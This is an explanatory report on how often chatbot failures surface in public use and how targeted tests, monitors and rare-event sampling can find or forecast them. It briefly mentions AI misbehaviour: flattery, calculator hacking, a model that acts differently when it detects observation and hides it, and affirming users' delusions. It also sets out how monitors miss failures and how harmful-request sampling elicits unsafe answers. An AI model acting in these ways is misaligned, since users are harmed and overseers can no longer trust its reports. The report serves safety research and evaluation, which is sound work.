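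Mass use made this failure easy to trigger, but its cause was still hard to find. Anthropic had also lowered the model's default level of effort on 4 March, which users noticed and disliked, and added the message-length instruction in April. Each change affected a different share of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Reports from early March were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. Similarly, what looked like normal variation in Claude's answers in August and September 2025 turned out to come from three infrastructure bugs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

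Automated code review might also have found the idle-session bug. Anthropic later gave its code-reviewing tool the faulty change along with the surrounding code. The tool found the bug with Opus 4.7, a newer model, but not with Opus 4.6. Engineers already knew the change was faulty, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the tool would have raised on other changes.

### Failures that were rare in ordinary use

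OpenAI's programming tool Codex provides one of the few cases with a published rate. Complaints about its performance increased around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025, but OpenAI's own use of Codex and its main product statistics showed nothing obviously wrong. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report on the investigation, explained that a bug in how the program chose words had made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence. In one example, an English answer about a programmer's code ended in Korean. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

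By the rule of three, seeing a failure with a rate of one in 400 takes about 1,200 sessions. A large company's programmers could easily run that many, so rarity only partly explains why staff missed the failure. Someone who sees one stray sentence in Korean will probably treat it as a fluke. OpenAI also responded to the complaints by moving all internal use onto the public set-up, so staff had been using a somewhat different one. The one-in-400 figure is an upper bound, and the true rate could be much lower.

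To investigate the complaints, OpenAI improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the computer that had handled it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. The investigation also led OpenAI to remove some older hardware that performed slightly worse and to change how Codex summarises long sessions. The team found no single large cause to explain a steady decline. Users had been right that something was wrong, but a large share of their complaints may have had no common cause.

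In June 2025, users began reporting that Google's Gemini chatbot sometimes got stuck in loops of self-criticism while attempting a task, writing lines such as "I am a failure", according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173*. A Google manager acknowledged the bug on 7 August. The company said it affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic, as Ars Technica's *Google Gemini struggles to write code* reported. The true rate could be far below 1%, so the figure doesn't show whether a few hundred representative prompts would have caught the bug.

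The strongest case for rarity concerns people in a mental-health crisis. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of ChatGPT's users showed signs of one:

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

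The estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

These figures describe people's circumstances, not how often the model failed. If the model mishandled one in ten of the messages that showed signs of psychosis or mania, that would be one failure per 100,000 messages overall. A random test of 10,000 prompts would probably miss it, while ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic would have produced about 25,000 cases a day.

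Small studies could easily miss people with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. If these participants resembled ChatGPT's users in general, an average of 0.7 of them would show such signs in a given week, and there is about a 50% chance that none would. The study found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, which was a useful warning but did not show how the chatbot behaved with someone who was delusional.

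The first signs came in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders at OpenAI received a wave of emails from users who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the company had not seen this behaviour before. At the time, OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or distress, so it could not tell how widespread the problem was.

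Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental-health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so the failure also occurred in a setting that the company's tests had covered poorly.

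Some of these harms were predictable. In 2020, when the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tested how OpenAI's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Public use revealed new forms of the problem, such as elaborate shared delusions, and led to an estimate of how many people were at risk.

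OpenAI had long included suicide and self-harm in its baseline safety tests, but not psychosis, mania and similar conditions. This may help explain why GPT-5 at first handled the second group much worse. In October 2025, the company compared two versions of the model on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations in each category. The August version gave acceptable answers 77% of the time on suicide and self-harm, and 27% of the time on psychosis, mania and similar conditions. The newer version scored 91% and 92%. The categories used different conversations, so the gap between 77% and 27% could partly reflect how hard each set was. Because the test used the worst cases, its results are a poor guide to ordinary conversations.

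OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on the October update and estimated that it had reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65% to 80% in these areas. It also used what it had learned from public use to add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models, and to build new tests around difficult long conversations. The size of the improvement is uncertain, partly because these conversations are rare, which also made the failure hard to find. OpenAI warned that small changes in how it detects them could alter its estimates considerably. Clinicians who rated the same answers also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

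### Failures that never become known cases

These cases cannot show how often public use finds failures that testing misses, because people only know about the failures that someone noticed. Flattery, goblins and sudden Korean are easy to recognise and amusing to share. Google's manager acknowledged the Gemini loop in reply to a meme account. A slightly wrong tax figure is much less likely to get that attention, even if it does more damage. In GPT-5.1, for example, users complained about the model's manner, while OpenAI's researchers found the calculator hacking.

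Failures that developers catch before release seldom become public. OpenAI described the goblins in early tests of GPT-5.5 because they were part of a problem users had already noticed. If testing stopped 990 failure modes in a model and the public found ten more, the published record would consist almost entirely of those ten, and a reader could easily conclude that testing doesn't work.

Developers also decide how much to disclose about failures after release. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote most of the detailed accounts here, usually after complaints had become hard to ignore. Both companies have reasons to present user feedback as a normal part of improving a product. Their accounts are candid about missed warnings, but they cover problems that the companies had already fixed or were fixing.

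Failures in Meta's agent Muse became public through a news report. People had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times since its launch in September 2026. That November, Reuters reviewed internal posts in which Meta employees described receiving messages that seemed meant for other people (*As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, 2026). One employee, who had never discussed banking with Muse, received two bank balances during a chat about fishing weather. Others got replies about a childcare request they had not made and orders they had not placed.

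The employees feared that Muse was mixing up accounts and exposing private data. Muse had also given made-up information about purchases, so it may have invented some of the messages. The company's own staff discovered the failure after release. They could read one another's complaints and see that they were alike, whereas a member of the public who received the same message would have had no easy way to learn that it had happened to anyone else.

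## How many of the failures that occur are ever noticed?

Users openly object to perhaps one chatbot failure in eight and formally report far fewer. These figures are rough, and they vary so much by type of failure that an average can be misleading.

### Adding detection to the arithmetic

The *detection chance*, *d*, is the probability that, once a failure has occurred, someone notices it and word reaches a person who can act on it. Each use produces a noticed failure with probability *p* × *d*, so

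chance of at least one noticed failure = 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*

A 95% chance of noticing at least one failure therefore takes about 3/(*pd*) uses, compared with about 3/*p* for one to occur. The table applies this to a failure that affects one message in a million.

| Detection chance (*d*) | Uses needed | Time at ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million | Under two minutes |
| 1 in 10 | 30 million | 17 minutes |
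| 1 in 1,000 | 3 billion | 29 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 trillion | 3.3 years |

A low detection chance can cancel the advantage of scale, because discovery depends on *nd*, the number of messages multiplied by the chance that a failure is reported. Suppose a company's staff send half a million messages a day and report half the failures they meet, while the public sends 2.5 billion and reports one failure in 10,000. Each group then gives the developer the equivalent of 250,000 messages a day in which every failure is reported. The public's messages are more varied, but that variety doesn't help expose a failure that anyone could trigger.

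Poor detection also leaves more failures in the system. In the even-spread system, about 0.004 failures per million uses remain after a billion uses with perfect detection. If *d* is one in 1,000, 4.3 per million remain, the same as after a million uses with perfect detection.

More use can make up for a low *d* only if *d* is above zero. Suppose users notice 10% of all failures. If every failure mode has a 10% chance of being noticed, ten times as much use compensates fully. But if users always notice a tenth of the modes and never notice the rest, a service with a billion users would find that tenth almost at once and never learn of the rest through its users. Most studies report averages, which can't distinguish these two cases.

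### What users report

Users rarely rate AI responses. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 programmers who used an AI coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the programmers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. About 2% of their conversations contained a rating.

The researchers also had a language model look for pleasure or annoyance in each programmer's next message. It found either in about 8% of turns, mostly annoyance, and its labels matched those of human readers in 75% of the cases they checked. This method produces far more signals than ratings do, but it still measures how people feel about an answer, and Nam and colleagues point out that a programmer can be satisfied with code that is subtly wrong.

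*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) estimated how often people object when an AI fails. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, and it judged that 62,557 contained a failure. Users gave a clear sign of trouble in 12% of the failed conversations and no sign in 79%. The remaining 9% were mixed.

The 79% probably overstates how many failures users missed. Most of the conversations were a single question and answer, so the user left without replying. In longer conversations, the silent share was 50%. Some silent users may have noticed the problem and given up. The labels also covered minor faults that some users may not have minded, such as answering a vague question without asking what the person meant.

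Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single questions to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and Claude still classed most of the remaining failures as invisible. But no user saw these answers, so nobody could have objected to them. Although the experiment is good evidence that the newer models fail less, it provides almost no evidence about whether people notice the remaining failures.

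Whether a failure is noticed also depends on the subject. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users are often experts and it is obvious when code doesn't run. Creative writing was associated with answers that missed what the user wanted without the user or the AI mentioning it.

In a smaller study, people rarely questioned doubtful answers even after a warning. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, recruited 45 frequent users of ChatGPT and Claude and installed a browser extension that used a second AI model to review every reply. During the first week, the extension hid its verdicts. When users wrote back after a flagged reply, they asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the answer 8.7% of the time. In the second week, with the warnings visible, this rose to 10.8%, which was not statistically significant. Outright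 challenges and corrections rose from 2.4% to 6.2%. Many of the flagged replies may have been fine, so these percentages are not direct estimates of *d*.

If users recognise 12% of failures and press a rating button for 2% of the ones they recognise, ratings would catch about one failure in 400. The real figure could easily be ten times higher or lower, since Google's programmers are not typical users and people may rate bad answers more often than ordinary ones.

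### When ratings reward the failure

Users sometimes rate failures more highly than the average conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for Claude conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. In some, Claude confirmed users' theories that government agents were stalking them. In others, it wrote every message a user sent to a romantic partner. Among over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

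When people regretted sending messages that Claude wrote, their ratings were well below average. But when people had visibly adopted a false belief, ratings were above average, and most of these people never expressed doubt. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Even so, a developer who relied on them would have treated some of the most harmful conversations as successes. OpenAI had trained the flattering GPT-4o update partly on such ratings.

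Written complaints are more useful than ratings. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints and corrections from real conversations. About 48% remained after they set aside those that reflected only personal taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. They then asked two models to improve the faulty answers, with and without the user's comment. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the comment and 70% without it. For the smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

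The researchers then asked a stronger model to judge which of the two revisions was better. When only the revision based on the comment had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. These numbers are uncertain, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic scoring of real conversations. The scoring was much more reliable in a second experiment with deliberately planted errors, where the judge chose correctly 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. AI reviewers seem to overlook some problems that users point out, so a developer can't simply replace user complaints with automated review.

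Transcripts can also look fine when something has gone wrong, as when a recipe reads well but produces an inedible cake. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a community-based effort to collect people's accounts of chatbot failures, some of which were not apparent from the conversations.

Outside researchers can look for problems that a company has ignored, but they usually have to work with old data. Potts and Sudhof used conversations from 2023 and 2024 because they knew of no comparable public collection for current models. Other researchers study failures after they become public. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classed 53% of 36 verifiable AI incidents as silent. It found that people typically detected infrastructure faults within minutes or hours, while faults in evaluations could stay hidden for months. The list omits incidents that nobody noticed, so the true share of silent ones is probably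 higher.

### Under-reporting in medicine

Drug regulators have measured their equivalent of *d* for decades. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared voluntary reports of side effects with the number found by intensive data collection. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. The median was still 85% in the 19 studies of serious reactions to particular drugs.

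If doctors report 6% of reactions, then *d* is 0.06 and regulators need about 17 times as much exposure as they would with perfect reporting. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has a 95% chance of occurring at least once among 30,000 patients, but regulators need 500,000 patients for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report.

The share of cases that get reported also varies widely between reactions. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) compared the number of reports with the number of cases expected from how widely doctors prescribed each drug. For statins, which lower cholesterol, reports covered between 0.01% and 44% of the expected cases, depending on the reaction. Two reactions with the same number of reports could therefore differ 4,400-fold in how often they happen.

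Severe drug reactions are more likely to be reported than mild ones, but many still go unreported. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. In a Chinese hospital study of cancer drugs, *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions*, staff who actively looked for reactions found 20 severe and 95 mild ones, while voluntary reports covered 15 severe and 15 mild ones. Active monitoring also found reactions 6.5 days sooner on average.

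Regulators can still find patterns in incomplete reports. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*, from the European Medicines Agency, describes statistical summaries for each pair of drug and reaction. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* explains how analysts compare the number of reports for a pair with the number they would expect from the rest of the database. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

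proportional reporting ratio = share of a drug's reports that mention the reaction / share of all other drugs' reports that mention it

A chatbot developer could use the same measure for versions of a model. Suppose 2% of complaints about a new version mention replies in the wrong language, compared with 0.4% of complaints about all other versions. The ratio is five, which justifies an investigation. The developer doesn't need to know *d* if it is the same for every kind of failure. If one failure in 1,000 leads to a complaint, the number of complaints about language and the total number of complaints are both a thousandth of the failures behind them, so the share stays the same.

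The method breaks down when people report some problems more readily than others. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* lists several known distortions in drug reports. Publicity about a side effect brings in more reports of it, and reports tend to surge after a drug's launch and then decline. Reports about some drugs can also mask a problem with another. Similarly, many complaints about a chatbot's flattery would reduce the share of complaints about everything else.

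Making reporting easier doesn't necessarily solve this. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that reports to the European database rose after a legal change took effect in 2012, but that the increase seemed to come mainly from patients and other non-professionals reporting non-serious reactions.

A chatbot company knows how many messages it handled and usually has the conversations, so it can turn reports into rates and search for failures that nobody reported. Drug regulators often can't calculate rates because they don't know how many people took a drug.

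### Automated monitoring and false alarms

In Sharma and colleagues' study, a small, cheap model screened 1.5 million Claude conversations and discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. In tests, it kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. A larger model then rated the severity of the remaining conversations. Clio, an Anthropic tool, grouped similar cases and summarised each group so that staff did not have to read private chats.

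Grouping can also reveal problems that nobody built a classifier to find. The summaries showed that a classifier looking for people who treated Claude as their master had also picked up people who made Claude call *them* master. The researchers warn that some summaries didn't match the underlying conversations.

Rare failures are harder to notice because false alarms can far outnumber them. Suppose a failure affects one use in a million, and a monitor catches 90% of cases but wrongly flags one good use in 1,000. In a billion uses, the monitor would flag 900 of the 1,000 failures, along with about a million good uses, so only about one flag in 1,100 would mark a real failure. At a minute each, reading all the flags would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for eight people. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, the monitor would produce a million false alarms within ten hours.

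Counting the flags doesn't help. Even if false alarms are independent, their number will vary by chance by about 1,000 from one billion uses to the next, so a new failure mode that added 900 flags would look like ordinary variation.

The monitor still makes the search far easier. For a 95% chance of including one failure, someone would need to read about three million random messages, but only about 3,300 random flagged messages. They would also have to recognise the real failure among thousands of false alarms.

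A second monitor could shorten the list. If it removes 999 of every 1,000 false alarms and keeps 90% of the real failures, 810 real failures and about 1,000 false alarms remain. This assumes that the two monitors make different mistakes. Two AI models may well make mistakes on the same cases, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

More common failures are much easier to monitor. Sharma and colleagues found that about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. With the same error rates, about two in five flagged conversations would be real cases.

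One false alarm per 1,000 uses is also an optimistic assumption when the failure is a matter of judgment. Elangovan and colleagues' reviewer flagged 43% of replies, mostly for minor concerns, and participants marked as unhelpful about a third of the warnings they rated. In an earlier check on 100 conversations, the reviewer agreed with the researchers 75% of the time on whether there was a problem, and an independent person agreed with them 71% of the time. Nobody can measure a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 when people disagree this often about what counts as a failure.

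### Failures that mass use exposes poorly

Some failures have a detection chance near zero for ordinary users, so adding users barely helps.

Users cannot recognise some errors. Someone who gets a wrong answer about tax may learn of the mistake a year later from the tax office and never connect it with the chatbot. Experts could find such errors by checking a random sample of answers, or by asking the chatbot questions whose answers they already know. If 3,000 checked answers were all correct, the rule of three would put the error rate below about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Developers could also ask users weeks later how the advice turned out.

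Some failures affect a person or a society slowly, without any single message being a failure. Someone may gradually lose confidence in their own judgment, for example. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations one at a time, and they acknowledge that this hides much of what happens to a person afterwards. Among the rated conversations in their data, potentially distorting ones became more common during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, different people were leaving ratings, or users had become more willing to confide.

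To detect slow effects, researchers have to follow the same people for months and compare them with others randomly assigned to use the system less or to use a different version. To detect effects on a society, they could compare places that adopted a system at different times. Mass use makes these comparisons harder, because once nearly everyone uses AI there is no comparison group left.

Some failures show up only across many conversations that each look harmless. Suppose a chatbot should recommend two equally good products equally often but picks one of them 52% of the time. No user could notice this, though the bias could move a lot of money across millions of conversations. A tester could detect it by asking the same question 10,000 times. The favoured product would come up about 5,200 times instead of 5,000, and chance typically moves the count by only about 50.

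People can also divide a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. A developer can detect this only by examining an account's conversations together or looking for links between accounts, which intrudes more on users' privacy than checking each conversation separately.

A model that behaves differently when it detects signs of observation may have many chances to misbehave in public use, since ordinary requests contain few signs of a test. But if the model also conceals what it has done, users have nothing to report. Researchers can give it the same task with and without signs of observation and compare the results. They can also check its account of its work against independent records, such as which files it changed, or study its internal processing for evidence that it distinguishes tests from real use. Each method can miss things, and a model that conceals its behaviour well could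 pass the first two.

Billions of consumer chats provide little evidence of how a model would behave with access the public lacks, such as control of a company's servers or permission to train other models. Developers can test this in simulated systems where mistakes do no damage, then record and check every action when staff first give a model such access for real. OpenAI found misbehaviour in its long-running model by observing it closely during limited internal use. But such uses are few, so even perfect detection gives limited assurance. If a company thoroughly checks 1,000 such runs in a year and finds no failures, it can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%.

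## Can small, targeted tests find or forecast the same failures?

Small, targeted tests can find many rare failures, and sometimes estimate how rare they are, with far fewer prompts than public use would take. Testers can choose prompts that are likely to cause failures. They can also sample from a model altered to fail more often and correct the estimated failure rate for the alteration, or measure how close a small set of prompts comes to causing a failure and extrapolate to a larger set. These methods work well only if testers already have the right kinds of prompt.

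### Searching where failures are likely

Red-teamers, automated attack programs and entrants in public competitions to break AI systems all try to make a model fail, while ordinary users mostly want help with something. The *gain* of a targeted test is the number of ordinary uses it replaces:

gain = failure rate in targeted tests / failure rate in ordinary use

In the earlier example, skilled testers caused a failure once in 20 tries, while ordinary users met it once in 10,000 messages, so the testers had a gain of 500. The gain can be far higher for rarer failures. If a tester can cause a one-in-a-million failure on half of all attempts, the gain is 500,000, and five attempts are more likely to reveal the failure than three million ordinary messages.

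The gain differs from failure to failure. A red team that specialises in getting forbidden content out of a model may have a gain of thousands for that failure, but its gain for a mistake about a medicine with a local brand name is zero if nobody on the team thinks to mention the name.

Even a well-chosen prompt may need many tries to expose a failure, because the model chooses its words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers collected 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

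Collecting those answers took over three million tries per model, but a more selective search can use less compute. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a method that starts many short partial answers, drops those that seem headed for a refusal or closely resemble others, and completes only the rest. It succeeded about as often as large-scale plain sampling, with 8% to 29% of the compute. Both methods used the same harmful prompts, which are uncommon in ordinary use, so the saving compared with ordinary use would be much larger.

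The variety of the failures also made retraining more effective. Attacks succeeded 24% of the time against models retrained on failures from the researchers' search, compared with 36% against models retrained on failures from plain sampling. A developer can therefore fix a failure without knowing how common it is.

But a developer who finds a failure this way still does not know how often users will meet it. A targeted test measures how often the model fails on prompts that can trigger the failure, but not how often users send such prompts. Suppose a certain kind of prompt draws a dangerous answer half the time. The model will then give a dangerous answer to one user message in 2,000 if one message in 1,000 is of that kind, but to only one in two billion if one in a billion is.

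Automated attacks can produce prompts that no ordinary user would write, such as strings of apparent nonsense. The chance of someone randomly typing a particular string of ten words from a list of 50,000 is about one in 10^47. But someone who knows the string can post it online, and the failure rate then depends on how many people copy it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) adds that automated searches can miss failures that do matter, because they look at the wrong kind of input or get stuck before finding the best attack.

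In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) designed a search that starts with random prompts and narrows them down in stages, keeping track of probabilities. For example, a tester might try 100 prompts, keep the ten that draw the longest answers, and make variations of those ten until there are 100 prompts that draw answers at least as long. Keeping the top ten again leaves prompts of a kind that makes up about one in 100 of the original mix, and another round leaves a kind that makes up one in 1,000. They tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for faults such as extremely long answers, and estimated the probability of those faults with as few as 200 prompts.

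However, the starting prompts came from a formula that picks word fragments at random, not from users. The researchers warn that their probabilities are not estimates of how often a failure happens in deployment, and the results varied substantially with the source of the prompts.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

*Importance sampling* is a standard statistical method for measuring rare events. The tester samples from a source that produces the event more often than it really happens, then counts each event as less than one to correct for the higher rate.

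Suppose a model, when asked a certain question, gives dangerous answer A once in 20,000 tries and dangerous answer B just as often. Its failure rate is one in 10,000, but the tester doesn't know this. The tester alters a copy of the model so that it gives A once in 10 tries and B once in 20. The original model is 2,000 times less likely than the copy to give A, so each A counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, and by the same calculation each B counts as 1/1,000.

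On average, 1,000 answers from the altered copy include 100 of A and 50 of B. Each group counts as 0.05 failures, so the total is 0.1 failures in 1,000 answers, or one in 10,000, which is the correct rate. The tester would need about 1.5 million answers from the original model to get an equally precise estimate.

The tester does not have to know the dangerous answers in advance. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer. The tester can do this for any answer that turns up, under both versions of the model. If *P* is the probability under the original model, *Q* the probability under the altered copy and *k* the number of answers, then

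estimated failure rate = (1/*k*) × sum of *P*/*Q* over all the answers that are failures

The estimate is right on average as long as the altered copy can produce every failure that the original can. If the copy never produced B, the estimate would be half the true rate, and the tester couldn't tell from the results that it was wrong.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate how often very small models produce rare outputs, using relatively few runs. They fed the models random strings of text and looked at how often a particular word or word fragment was the most likely to come next. They measured the true rates by running over four billion random inputs of each type, then chose targets with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run a model only about 65,000 times, too few for plain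 sampling to give a useful estimate. Importance sampling gave the best estimates of the methods they tried.

Wu and Hilton altered the inputs instead of the model, making the target more likely and then correcting for how unusual each input was. Any red-teaming method can estimate the failure rate in the same way if the tester can calculate how likely each input is in normal use. Wu and Hilton could do this because they had generated the inputs themselves, but nobody has a formula for the probability that a real person will send a particular message.

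The method also fails if the search finds no input that triggers the failure, because the estimate is then zero. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton tried fitting a statistical distribution to the model's internal values and estimating how often they would reach the level that produces the target output. This was less accurate than importance sampling in their tests, but it does not require any examples of the failure.

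Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, developed another method that works on internal values. They found that it did well when overestimates and underestimates mattered about equally. When underestimates mattered much more, Wu and Hilton's method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risks may prefer to overestimate.

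Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full answers from larger models. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then added a multiple of that difference to the model's activity as it wrote, which made harmful answers more common. To keep the altered model close to the original, they could blend the two or use the altered model only for the opening of each answer. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so they could estimate a rate of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

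That is good enough for a rough estimate. With a gain of 20, 500 samples are equivalent to about 10,000 plain ones, which would contain one such failure on average. The researchers could also check their method only against failures common enough to appear in 10,000 plain samples, so the size of the gain is less certain for rarer failures.

Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They used another AI model to reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. An accurate rate for one prompt therefore does not reliably predict the rate for everyone who asks roughly the same thing. The method also requires access to the model's internals and an automatic judge, which can make mistakes.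 The researchers suggest simulating ordinary users' prompts as a next step.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, measured much rarer events by estimating how often a small model that writes children's stories would produce text that is very hard to read. Their program cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and tends to keep the new version if it is harder to read. Repeating this many times, with a gradually stronger preference for difficult text, produces stories that the model would almost never write otherwise. The researchers then reweight the results to estimate how rare those stories are.

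With eight million stories, the method reached some that the model would write only about once in a hundred trillion tries, according to the plain-language summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. Such a rate is too low to check by plain sampling. Dorman and colleagues found that some estimates for the rarest stories might change substantially with longer runs, though they were probably the right order of magnitude.

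Their approach works best when a score rises gradually on the way to the failure, as reading difficulty does. Many AI failures have no obvious score like this. For example, it is hard to say when an answer is halfway to revealing another customer's bank balance. The researchers note that for such failures, testers would have to invent a measure that rises smoothly and correlates with the failure.

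Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate failure rates without altering the model. They start many answers to the same prompt, each with equal weight, and pause at intervals to group the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. They copy answers in the groups that seem more likely to fail and drop some from crowded groups, but keep each group's total weight the same. For example, one answer might become ten copies, each with a tenth of its weight. The total weight of the answers that end in failure is the estimated failure rate.

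The estimate is correct on average however the researchers group the answers, but its precision depends heavily on the grouping. For a toxic-story failure with a rate of about one in 80,000, the best grouping had a gain of 2.2 over plain sampling. Grouping by toxicity score alone and grouping at random were both worse than plain sampling, with gains of 0.38 and 0.18. Even with the best grouping, estimates from separate runs varied by more than the failure rate, so a developer would have to average many runs.

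Sampling from the original model has an advantage when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues broadened their definition of a toxic story to include milder cases and reused the samples they already had. Their best estimates stayed within about 2% of the reference rate. Two methods that aim their samples at a chosen failure gave rates about 60% too low, because they had concentrated on the worst stories and produced too few of the milder ones.

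### Extending a trend

Testers can also measure a failure where it is common and extrapolate to where it is rare. Pernice and Aranguri blended a small model, Qwen 3 4B, in varying proportions with a version whose tendency to refuse had been removed, and measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request. As the original model's share grew, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell in nearly a straight line, so they extended the line to estimate the rate for the unblended original.

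This took up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling, but the task was easier than measuring a rate, because the method only had to distinguish requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries from requests it would never comply with in that many. The method needs a second model that fails often, and the researchers warn that the straight line may not hold in other settings.

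Jones and colleagues extend a trend across prompts instead. Their method relies on each prompt's *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that one fixed prompt produces a given behaviour when the model answers it repeatedly. A prompt that fails once in 500 tries will usually look harmless in a test that tries it once, but its elicitation probability is evidence about how bad the worst prompts in a larger set might be. The forecast takes four steps:

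1. Take a small test set, such as 1,000 prompts, from the same mix that users will send, and measure each prompt's elicitation probability, *p*.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of the share of prompts that scored at least as high. That share is 1 in 1,000 for the top prompt, 2 in 1,000 for the next, and so on. Fit a straight line through the ten points.
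4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in *n*, where *n* is the number of prompts expected after release. Read off the score there and convert it back into a probability.

If *S* is the share of prompts that score above *x*, the fitted line is ln *S* = *ax* + *b*, where *a* is negative. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the forecast score, −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values from any distribution follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that gives a straight line.

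On this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies ln *p* for the worst prompt by the same factor. If the line gives a failure probability of 0.1% for the worst prompt in 100 and 1% for the worst in 1,000, ln *p* rises from −6.9 to −4.6, so the factor is two-thirds. Applying that factor twice more gives forecasts of 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000. A developer whose worst prompt in a test of 1,000 fails once in 100 tries should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 user prompts to fail about once in eight.

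The researchers tested their forecasting method with requests for dangerous information about 19 substances. They had a model generate up to 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from small sets and compared them with results from much larger ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the research, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

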